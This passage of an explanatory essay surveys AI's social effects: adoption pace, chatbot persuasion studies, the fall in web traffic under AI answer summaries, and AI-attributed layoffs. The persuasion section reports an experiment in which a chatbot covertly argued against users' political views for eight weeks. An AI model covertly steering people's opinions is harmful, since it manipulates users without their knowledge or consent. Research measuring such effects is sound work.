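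Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to arrive more slowly, at the pace people and organisations change, and they point to a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The results from METR and Epoch fit this view well so far, though Fable 5.2's jump in a few weeks is a reason not to assume the gap will last.

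### Persuasion and the information ecosystem

The Nation's article on cheating also warned that interested parties would use chatbots to influence and confuse the public with endless text produced without concern for truth. Chatbots have since become very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was better than debate champions at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

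Hidden persuasion worked much less well. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. On this evidence, a chatbot that argues openly for a cause is more dangerous than one with a slight slant in everyday use. But the experiment covered only one policy, and a 1-point shift among hundreds of millions of users could still decide a close election.

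Even without persuading anyone, chatbots may also affect the information ecosystem (the publishers, platforms, search tools and readers through which a society produces and checks knowledge). Moxley says traffic to Writing Commons, a free site he founded to help students write, has fallen dramatically since Google began answering questions with AI summaries. This is one site owner's account, and other causes are possible. Lo calls this use of AI to find things out an "AI answer economy" and thinks many readers will stop checking sources.

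### Jobs

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

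Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because the first adds up dismissals over three and a half years while the second compares current employment with a trend. A dismissed graphic designer is also unlikely to find work building data centres. Like a teacher's list of cheating cases, the layoff count depends on what someone noticed and chose to report. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It may also stop hiring junior staff because a chatbot does their work, which a layoff count would miss.
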